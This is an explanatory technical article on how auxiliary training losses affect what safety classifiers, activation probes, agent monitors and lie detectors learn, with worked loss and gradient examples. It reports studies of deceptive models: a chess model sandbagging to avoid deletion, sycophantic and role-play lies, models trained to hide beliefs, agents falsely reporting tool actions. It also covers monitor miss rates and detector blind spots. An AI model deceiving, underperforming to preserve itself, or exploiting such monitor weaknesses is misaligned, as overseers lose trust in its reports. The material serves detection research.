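# Auxiliary training objectives and what safety classifiers learn to generalize on

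## Safety classifiers and auxiliary objectives

A safety classifier is a model that scores an input, an output or a transcript for harm, deception or falsehood. Companies that offer large language models use them to block dangerous requests and to stop AI agents before they do damage. Researchers also use them to look for lies in a model's writing. Developers train many of these classifiers by labelling requests or conversations as harmful or harmless, then adjusting the classifier until its scores match the labels.

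An auxiliary objective is an additional training loss that developers add only to improve the main task. For example, they might train a safety classifier to identify the type of harm in a request as well as detect harm, even if nobody uses the type label. They hope this improves detection, especially on requests unlike those in the training data.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) introduces a dataset that pairs every harmful request with a similar harmless one. One harmful request is "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and its harmless counterpart replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". A good classifier flags only the first, but the information it can use to tell them apart depends heavily on the type of classifier.

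### What the classifiers read

Qwen3Guard is a family of prompt and response classifiers built on the Qwen3 language models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the generative version receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue, then writes a verdict and a category. When classifying an assistant's response, it also writes whether the assistant refused. A streaming version scores text token by token as it arrives. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes the streaming version as having two classification heads, one for safety and one for the harm category.

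A monitor is a safety classifier that watches the conversations or actions of another AI system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used one by default on several of its plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before the agent carries them out. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision, and they removed tool results because these can contain hostile instructions. If a user sent the printer request to an agent with a web browser, this kind of monitor would receive the request and the agent's attempt to order a printer, but not the agent's reasons.

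A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a language model's internal activations rather than on text. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a request. The simpler of the two designs that Wu and Wei tested fits a logistic regression to one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 3,584 weights. The larger design, which they took from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), covers every layer at every token and has 100,352 weights. Both need little extra compute because the language model computes the activations anyway. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail built on a frozen model's representations, falls somewhere between a probe and a full classifier. Some versions track how risk develops from one token to the next.

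Lie detectors estimate whether a model believes what it has just said. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced one called the Did-You-Lie probe. Suppose the model answers the printer request by claiming to know nothing about printers. Researchers then ask the model whether it lied in its last message and feed the probe the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. The same study compared three other detectors. The first is a judge model that reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. The second is an older probe that averages over the tokens of the reply. The third uses only the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

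Auxiliary objectives matter only when developers train the classifier. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, note that many monitors are general language models with a suitable prompt. Anthropic describes the Claude Code monitor, for example, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed template of instructions. Fine-tuned classifiers and probes have a classification loss to which developers can add an auxiliary one, but prompted monitors do not.

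### The second loss

The usual arrangement is a shared encoder with separate heads. The encoder is the large part of the network, and it turns the printer request into a list of numbers. A small output layer, the main head, turns those numbers into a probability of harm. A second small layer, the auxiliary head, turns the same numbers into something else, for example a type of harm. Each head has its own loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct label, and training lowers the weighted sum:

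L = L_main + λ · L_aux

The auxiliary weight λ sets how much the second loss counts. At λ = 0, the classifier trains on the verdict alone. Suppose the main head gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct verdict, "harmful", and the auxiliary head gives 0.5 to the correct type, "fraud". With cross-entropy loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer), L_main is 0.22 and L_aux is 0.69. If λ = 0.3, the total loss is 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.43.

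L_main adjusts the main head, L_aux adjusts the auxiliary head, and both adjust the encoder, so the auxiliary task can influence the verdict only through the encoder. The simplest probes are linear heads on a frozen language model, so adding a second head with its own weights would have no effect on the first. To influence the verdict, an auxiliary loss needs a trainable layer that both heads use.

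At deployment, developers no longer need the auxiliary labels or λ, and they can discard the auxiliary head and keep only the encoder and main head. The auxiliary task then adds no computation when the classifier runs. A generative classifier such as Qwen3Guard has no separate heads to remove. It generates its extra outputs as text, so if the verdict comes first, an operator can avoid them by stopping generation after it.

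*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic account of why this might work. Caruana proposed treating the labels of extra tasks as an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some hypotheses over others. A network that must predict several things from one hidden layer will tend to learn features that are useful for more than one of them. In a simulated driving problem, a network learned to steer while also predicting eight other properties of the road, such as the position of its edges. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on the same images to steer alone. When Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which kept their overall distribution but broke their connection to each example, the advantage disappeared. It must therefore have come from the information in the labels and not from having more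 outputs. Extra tasks did not always help. In a model of pneumonia risk, one additional output improved the ranking of low-risk patients but slightly worsened it for others, and Caruana advised testing the method on each new problem.

Later work on deep networks supports this caution. In *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning*, Liebel and Körner (2018) trained an image network on two main tasks, estimating distance and labelling objects in street scenes, then added auxiliary tasks with easily obtained labels. Adding weather classification cut the distance error from 0.067 to 0.057 but lowered the object-labelling score from 72.8% to 65.6%. Adding the time of day made both main tasks worse. Liebel and Körner conclude that auxiliary tasks can improve performance, but only one main task improved, and only with one of the two additions. A loss of main-task performance caused by training on another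 task is called negative transfer.

### What an auxiliary objective is not

An auxiliary objective is most easily confused with extra training data. Adding a thousand requests labeled harmful or harmless gives L_main more examples, but the formula still has one term. An auxiliary objective adds a new kind of label, which may be applied to examples the developers already had, as in Caruana's driving experiment. The distinction is less clear when an auxiliary task brings its own examples. A classifier that also learns to detect sabotage by AI agents trains on new text as well as new labels, and a fair experiment has to separate their effects.

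Extra input features have to be available whenever the classifier runs. An annotator may have commented on the printer request that "passable" implies an intention to spend the notes. Live requests won't come with such comments, so the comment can't be an input, but the classifier can learn to predict it during training. Caruana did the same with hospital laboratory results, which doctors would not yet have when deciding whether to admit a patient. Some information works better as an output even when it is available as an input. In a small artificial problem, the error was 0.0648 without a related quantity, 0.0647 with it as an extra input, and 0.0631 with it as an extra output. The gain from using it as an output is under 3%, on a function that Caruana contrived for the purpose, so the result shows little more than that the effect is possible.

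Pretraining differs from an auxiliary objective in its timing. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers later train it as a classifier without the text-prediction loss. An auxiliary loss is added to the classification loss, and the model trains on both at once. The same task can therefore be used for pretraining or as an auxiliary objective. Caruana saw an advantage in training tasks simultaneously, because they can help each other, whereas a task learned first gets no help from one learned later.

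Multitask learning is the broader practice of training one model on several tasks, and often every task matters in its own right. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, and its users want all three answers. The training computation can be the same as with an auxiliary objective, but the standard of success differs. Worse refusal detection would be a defect in WildGuard, whereas it would be acceptable if refusal detection were only auxiliary and the verdict on harm improved. Qwen3Guard's harm category could be a task in its own right or an auxiliary objective, depending on whether the operator uses it.

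For safety classifiers, the auxiliary objectives in use or under study fall into five families:

- With finer labels, the classifier predicts details of the case alongside the verdict, such as that the printer request concerns fraud or that its author has disguised it.
- With other classification tasks, the same model also learns to answer different questions, often about different material, such as whether an AI agent took a dangerous action that nobody requested.
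- With explanations, it learns to write down why the printer request is harmful.
- With text prediction or reconstruction, it learns to continue the request word by word, or to rebuild the text or its activations from a damaged or compressed version.
- With agreement between versions of a case, a loss penalises the classifier for giving different scores to the printer request and to a paraphrase of it.

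### Core features, shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A core feature is a property that determines the label wherever the classifier is used. In the printer request, the core feature is the aim of making money that will pass as real. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If every harmful request about money in the training set contained the word "counterfeit" and no harmless one did, a classifier could label all of those requests correctly from that word alone. It would then miss the printer request, which does not contain the word.

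Wu and Wei found this weakness in real datasets. On many public safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone, and on some of them a probe comes close to its best possible score after 32 labelled examples. Their twins help because two requests that share nearly all their words leave few verbal shortcuts. While generating the pairs, Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, and used those words on the other side in later pairs.

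Classifiers can rely on shortcuts subtler than a single word. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing lie-detection probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, and the researchers call for training data that separates truth from the concepts that usually accompany it.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its source, format or kind of harm differs from those in the training data. The printer request would be OOD for a classifier trained only on requests about weapons. It would also be OOD for a classifier trained only on direct questions if it appeared inside a role-play script or in an e-mail that an agent was processing. A classifier that relies on a core feature should still work on OOD inputs, but one that relies on a shortcut may not. Testing on data from the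 same source as the training data usually won't reveal which kind of feature a classifier relies on.

### Measuring performance

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe's error.

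AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving a set of scores between 0 and 1 would leave it unchanged, but a classifier that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. Researchers often prefer AUROC because it separates the quality of the ranking from the choice of threshold, and *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. An operator still has to choose a threshold, however. In the study by Cooney and colleagues, the older probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to conceal something, but at its chosen threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements) was 0.52, barely better than chance.

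Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident about 60 requests and right on 48 of them, the gap in that group is 10 percentage points. If it is 60% confident about another 40 and right on 24, the gap in that group is zero. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an ECE of 0.06.

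F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags). It is a common measure for prompt and response classifiers; *Predict, Don't React* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare a streaming classifier with its rivals. Like plain accuracy, F1 can hide a shortcut. Here is an invented test of a classifier that relies heavily on the word "counterfeit":

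| Group | Requests | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, contains "counterfeit" | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Harmless, does not contain it | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Harmful, does not contain it | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Harmless, contains "counterfeit" | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 917 | 91.7% |

Precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.92. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, is 30%. The printer request is in that subgroup, and a shopkeeper's question about how to recognise counterfeit notes is in the subgroup with 40% accuracy.

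The measure works only if someone has identified the right groups and collected enough examples of each, which is hard for rare events. Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The monitor missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and 17% of the real cases. Combining the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, close to the synthetic figure alone. The 17% is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

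## Why correct labels do not settle which feature a classifier uses

A classifier can get every training label right by relying on the wrong property. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from several models, but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model. The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could also tell one model's honest texts from another's.

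Let y be the label, c the core feature and s the shortcut. Suppose that every label is correct and that c = s = y on every training example. A classifier that computes its score from c then gives the same outputs on those examples as one that applies the same formula to s. The loss L_main is therefore the same for both, and minimising it favours neither.

The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The study found examples in medical imaging, language processing and health records, and the predictors often behaved very differently from one another in deployment.

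### When a second loss can separate two features

When the main losses of the two classifiers are equal, they cancel, and the difference between the total losses is

L(s) − L(c) = λ · [L_aux(s) − L_aux(c)]

The second loss therefore has to treat the two features differently. It can do so through its targets, through its inputs, or by changing what the network can easily learn.

In the earlier example, the word "counterfeit" is enough to identify every harmful training request about money. If every harmful request in the set were fraud, adding the label "fraud" would give the encoder no information beyond the harmful label. A label for what the person plans to do with the notes (spend them, sell them, pay a debt) would add information. Because "counterfeit" appears in all the harmful requests, it can't distinguish one plan from another, so the encoder has to extract something about the aim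 to predict the plan.

A loss can also use inputs on which the features differ, even if nobody has labelled them as harmful or harmless. For example, a classifier that relies on the word "counterfeit" would score the printer request differently from a paraphrase containing that word, and a loss could penalise the difference. Training on examples from another classification task might also discourage reliance on the word, if they happen to include cases where only one of the two features, the word or the aim, is present.

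Finally, an auxiliary loss can limit how much information the encoder carries, or make one feature easier to compute than the other. This can backfire because the easier feature is often the shortcut. For example, a penalty on complexity would probably push the classifier to rely on a single word rather than infer someone's intentions.

Even a well-chosen auxiliary task can put the core feature into the encoder without making the verdict depend on it. The formula leaves out this case because it compares a classifier that uses only c with one that uses only s, and a large network can use both. It can use the aim for the auxiliary head and the word for the main head, and both losses will be low.

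### Why networks settle on the easier feature

When the loss does not distinguish between two features, which one the network uses depends on its learning biases. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They generated artificial data with two features and made one more available by scaling it up. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the scaled-up one. With enough scaling, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other.

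Linear models showed almost none of this bias in the experiments. Adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity created it, and deeper networks had more of it. This is only partly reassuring for linear probes, because their inputs are activations from a very deep network, which has already made some features much more prominent than others.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a similar ordering when several cues are equally valid. For instance, image networks relied on colour rather than orientation. According to the study, many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses the simple cue. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

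More data may or may not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the classifier p with the lowest value of

K(p) + N · D(p)

where K(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the classifier's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a classifier based on the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on the shortcut, but saves 0.05 bits per label. It becomes the better choice after 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 examples. If the two features predict the training labels equally well, the saving is zero and no number of examples is enough. A developer who doubles the dataset without adding cases where the features disagree has changed nothing in this calculation.

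The same model implies that too much data can do harm. A complicated cue specific to each data source may predict the labels slightly better than the core feature does, and with enough examples the learner will use that cue despite its complexity. Marty and colleagues tested both effects on images of handwritten digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a bank of watermarks as the complicated one. The networks changed features roughly as the theory predicted. Handwritten digits are very different from safety data, but a classifier trained on dozens of merged datasets could plausibly learn each one's formatting in the same way.

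### Lie detectors that learned the setting

The most direct evidence of this problem in a safety classifier comes from the August 2026 study by Hopkins and colleagues. They wanted to know whether earlier lie detectors had failed because researchers trained them on artificial lies, such as text the model had not written itself. So they collected lies that open models told of their own accord under pressure, then fine-tuned the same models to recognise them.

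The study used 12 settings. In some, a model contradicted a fact it had stated correctly elsewhere. In others, it underperformed on purpose. For example, a chess-playing model chose the worse of two moves after being warned that a rating above 1200 would lead to its deletion. In some settings, the model saw examples in which a star always marked the right answer, then a question in which the star marked a wrong one. It picked the starred answer and gave reasons that never mentioned the star. Other settings had the model agree with a user's mistaken opinion or play a role, such as a press officer who blames a drug recall on packaging when the real concern is contamination. The full collection has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

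To label a response, the researchers first asked the model the question neutrally and recorded its answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure. If the second answer conflicted with the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Google's open Gemma-3 models. Each transcript ended with a question such as "Did you lie?", and the detector predicted yes or no as a single token. The researchers trained it on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per group, and tested it on the other half. On the lie types it had trained on, AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95 after. On the held-out types, it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75. Without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the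 lie type and the prompt, so on held-out types the fine-tuned detector was barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned.

Training on one lie type did not transfer to the others, and combining datasets did not help. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps, or about 400 examples. That speed suggests the model learned an easy feature, although a capable model can also quickly learn to output information it already represents.

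Transfer between settings gives better evidence of which feature a detector uses than correct labels do. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could draw with text characters worked well on chess sandbagging, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

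Larger models did very well without training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted, which left so little room for improvement that experiments on it were inconclusive. However, it was identifying its own lies, which may have been more obvious than Gemma's, so the gap between the two models does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also come from one training method (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights) and from controlled settings.

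A detector may score poorly on held-out lies even if it has not learned a shortcut, because there may be no single core feature to learn. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes across several deception datasets and found that the best layer varied by dataset and that no type of lie was consistently the easiest to detect. If models represent a sycophantic answer and a deliberate chess blunder in unrelated ways, a detector trained on one will miss the other even if it has learned the right feature for the one it was trained on.

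### What an auxiliary objective could repair

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. They did not test any auxiliary objective, so we can only infer whether one could help in each case.

One explanation is that the model has no access to the cause of its answer. In the star setting, the star may determine the choice while the model's later explanation draws only on the question. The model would then have no lie to confess, and training it to answer "yes, I lied" would require it to report a fact it cannot access. In the prompting experiments, models did better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than about themselves. This result fits that explanation, but it also fits the researchers' suggestion that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when questioned directly.

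No loss can recover information that the network doesn't have. But the star is still visible in the transcript, and the researchers know from the neutral question how the model answers without it. A detector could be trained on the auxiliary task of predicting whether removing the cue would change the answer. This might work for causes that leave a trace in the text. The detector would then be inferring the cause from the text, as an outside reader would, and it could easily learn to look for stars specifically. The auxiliary target would favour something more general only if training included several kinds of cue.

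Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some lies are reflexive rather than strategic. They compare a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden with a poker player who bluffs to change an opponent's mind. Both create a false belief, but only the poker player acts because of what someone else will believe. An experimenter has to change the situation to tell which of these a model is doing. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

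Repeated tests of this kind could supply an auxiliary label, such as whether the model makes the same false statement to a listener who already knows the truth. Unlike the main label, this one would vary among the lies, so it could separate a classifier that detects strategy from one that detects agreement. But the training data would need to include both kinds of lie, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack strategic examples they can label with confidence. If all the lies are reflexive, the auxiliary label is the same for each of them and adds nothing. Where good labels of this kind exist, correcting the main label would be simpler than adding a second one.

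The remaining explanation is that the context changes what the model believes. The press officer may not be contradicting a belief if the model holds a different one while it plays the part. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, and it was very hard to get the model to say otherwise. When they used more theatrical prompts, however, the model nearly always gave its real identity once it was told it could stop roleplaying. A labelling method that compares answers across contexts would label the false identity a lie in both cases.

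Here some of the labels are wrong, which is worse than both features fitting them equally well. Random errors would penalise both features equally, but these errors follow the context, so a detector of context switches fits them and a detector of lies does not. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the context predicts every label. The context detector's loss can approach zero. The lie detector's answers differ from a tenth of the labels, so its average loss is at least 0.33, which it reaches at 90% confidence. For its total loss to match the context detector's, its auxiliary loss has to be lower by 0.33/λ, or about 1.1 at λ = 0.3. A balanced yes-or-no auxiliary label can't make that much difference, since going from guessing to certainty reduces the loss by only 0.69. Raising λ would help in this example, but only if the network could not learn both features.

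The original labels contained many errors. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of them overall and 46% in the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when told it wrote the message. In the ordinary sycophancy setting, a hint sometimes shifted the model's answer at random, but the original labels counted every shift towards the user's opinion as a lie. The revised labels may also contain errors. On samples of about ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all of the sycophancy cases but only 60% of the games.

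Better evidence of what a model believes does not by itself produce a better detector. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One writes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Three of their four detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these 13 models. The fourth, which uses the written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that are readable there. Label errors therefore cannot explain every failure to transfer, although moving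 from prompted to trained lying may have made the task harder in other ways.

Another option is to choose a label that doesn't depend on belief. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI agents told their users with the record of what their tools had done. Probes trained on these labels detected outright false claims with an AUROC of 0.979. However, the probes caught only 18.9% of the 37 transcripts with such claims at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns. The labels are easier to check, but they can't establish the agent's intent.

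### A truth probe with two meanings

It is hard to know which features coincide in real lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which they coincide exactly. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should give the true value to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite value to a user who claims to be a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so the letter the model writes does not reveal the bit.

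A researcher who wants a truth probe might fit it on the ally conversations, where the model is honest. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are identical. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement of labels perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe to either label therefore gives the same weights. In rival conversations the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one.

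The experiments compared probes fitted only on ally conversations with probes fitted on both ally and rival conversations. The scores below are AUROCs for predicting the true bit on new rival conversations, at the model's final layer. Some models had learned from rewards how to play, and others were only told to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
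|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

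The last column shows that another linear probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable when the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006. The ally-fitted probe ranked the rival conversations by the prescribed answer, or by something very close to it. In the bottom two rows, the labels were just as ambiguous, but the probe mostly followed the truth. Jayabahu tried to predict the outcome from how often a model deceived or how confident it was, and neither worked across models.

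In a second experiment, Jayabahu kept the model fixed, giving Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and fitting a new ally probe for each one. These probes' truth scores on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one reference prompt and reused for the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one of the prompts, the new probe and the reused probe both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe scored 0.986. A developer could not have determined which of the two to deploy by validating them on honest conversations.

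Fitting the probe on both ally and rival conversations helps separate truth from the prescribed answer, but it does this by adding labelled data to the main objective, not by adding an auxiliary loss. It also roughly doubled the number of examples, from about 350 to 700, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Predicting the prescribed answer as an auxiliary task on ally conversations would add nothing, because the probe already has those labels. An auxiliary loss is more promising when a developer has rival conversations but doesn't know which answers are true, as is likely with a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Consistency losses for truth are an attempt to use such unlabelled cases.

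The perfect scores call for caution because the prompt states the bit, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. However, no model deceived reliably in that version. The game also uses one-token answers, and lies in ordinary prose may not separate as cleanly.

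### Core features that the final layer underuses

Jayabahu's probes recovered a feature that was already present. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found much the same in ordinary classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

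To fix this, they kept the encoder, discarded the final layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. On the standard version of the bird data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tried it on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

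In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this works, since earlier studies had reported gains even without a balanced set. They varied the balance of groups while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the new set was better balanced than the original training data. The benefit comes from more examples on which the features disagree, so retraining on more of the same data does not provide it.

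Training a new linear layer on a network's features does not always recover the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of images, with a simple digit on top that always matched the training label and a harder image below that was the core feature. The network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear layer could still recover the lower image when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but recovery failed when it was a photograph of a car or truck. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core feature well only if it predicts the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. Harmful intent may often fail this condition, since people disagree far more about intent than about whether a word is present.

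The right remedy depends on whether the encoder already represents the core feature. If it does, an auxiliary task that teaches the same feature adds little, and the final layer needs training examples on which the features predict different labels. If it doesn't, a new final layer can't supply the feature, but an auxiliary task that requires it can help the encoder learn it. A developer can check this by fitting a new final layer on a small balanced set, which takes minutes with stored activations. The new layer's worst-group accuracy is also a fair baseline for any auxiliary objective.

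## How a second loss changes the features a shared model relies on

Training changes the shared encoder in many small steps, and the effect of a single auxiliary step on the main loss is easy to calculate.

### One auxiliary step

Let θ be the shared parameters, g the gradient of the main loss and a the gradient of the auxiliary loss. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With a learning rate η, the auxiliary part of one step changes θ by −ηλa. If the step is small, the main loss changes by approximately

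ΔL_main ≈ −ηλ (g · a)

The dot product g · a multiplies the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The auxiliary step lowers the main loss when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative.

This approximation ignores curvature. If β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the main loss can change, the true change in that loss is at most −ηλ(g · a) + ½βη²λ²|a|². A positive dot product therefore guarantees an improvement only while ηλ is below 2(g · a) / (β|a|²). If the auxiliary weight is too large, the step can overshoot and raise the main loss even when its direction is helpful.

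The dot product of the two gradients also changes during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one parameter, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so a small step on the auxiliary loss also lowers the main loss. At θ = 5 they are −10 and 10, so the same kind of step raises it. With λ = 1, joint training stops at θ = 5 because the gradients cancel. The main loss there is 25, whereas training on the main task alone would bring it to zero. Du and colleagues switch off the auxiliary loss whenever the gradients conflict, but they warn that gradient similarity is a local quantity and can't be used to predict how training will end.

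### Training gradients and deployment gradients

Developers calculate g on training data. For unfamiliar inputs, the gradient of the main loss on deployment data matters instead, but developers can't calculate it without deployment labels.

Suppose the encoder has two shared parameters. One sets how strongly it passes on the core feature, the person's aim, and the other does the same for the shortcut, the word "counterfeit". The vectors below are negative gradients, so a positive number means that relying more on a feature lowers the loss. Negating both gradients leaves their dot product unchanged.

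In training, the main gradient is (0.4, 0.9), where the first number is for the aim and the second is for the word. Relying on either feature lowers the loss, but relying on the word lowers it faster. In deployment, the gradient is (0.4, −0.5). Relying on the aim still lowers the loss, but relying on the word now raises it, because the printer request lacks the word and shopkeepers' questions contain it.

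A developer is considering two auxiliary tasks. Task A, with gradient (0.8, 0.1), might be to predict what the person plans to do with the notes. Task B, with gradient (0.1, 1.0), might be to predict which entry on a list of suspicious words the request matches.

| Auxiliary task | Dot product in training | Dot product in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.8, 0.1) | 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.41 | 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27 |
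| B (0.1, 1.0) | 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94 | 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46 |

B looks more than twice as useful as A in training, but it makes the classifier worse in deployment. The training and deployment gradients differ only in the shortcut coordinate, by 1.4. This difference lowers A's value by 0.14 between the two columns, because A's shortcut component is 0.1, and lowers B's by 1.4, because B's is 1.0. An auxiliary task is safer when it has little effect on the features whose usefulness will change, but a developer has to know or guess which features those are.

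Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, doesn't solve the problem. In training it is 0.52 for A and 0.95 for B. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) takes a cosine of 1 to mean that the auxiliary labels teach the same features as the main task and add nothing useful, so the best labels should have a cosine between 0 and 1. This would suggest that B adds little, but we still couldn't tell whether the feature it duplicates is the aim or the word.

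Like B, a step on the main loss alone makes deployment performance worse, because the dot product of the main loss's training and deployment gradients is 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29. Adding A with weight λ changes the total to −0.29 + 0.27λ, which is positive only if λ is above about 1.07. At λ = 0.3, A would offset a little over a quarter of the harm. A well-chosen auxiliary task with a small weight may therefore slow the classifier's drift towards the shortcut without reversing it.

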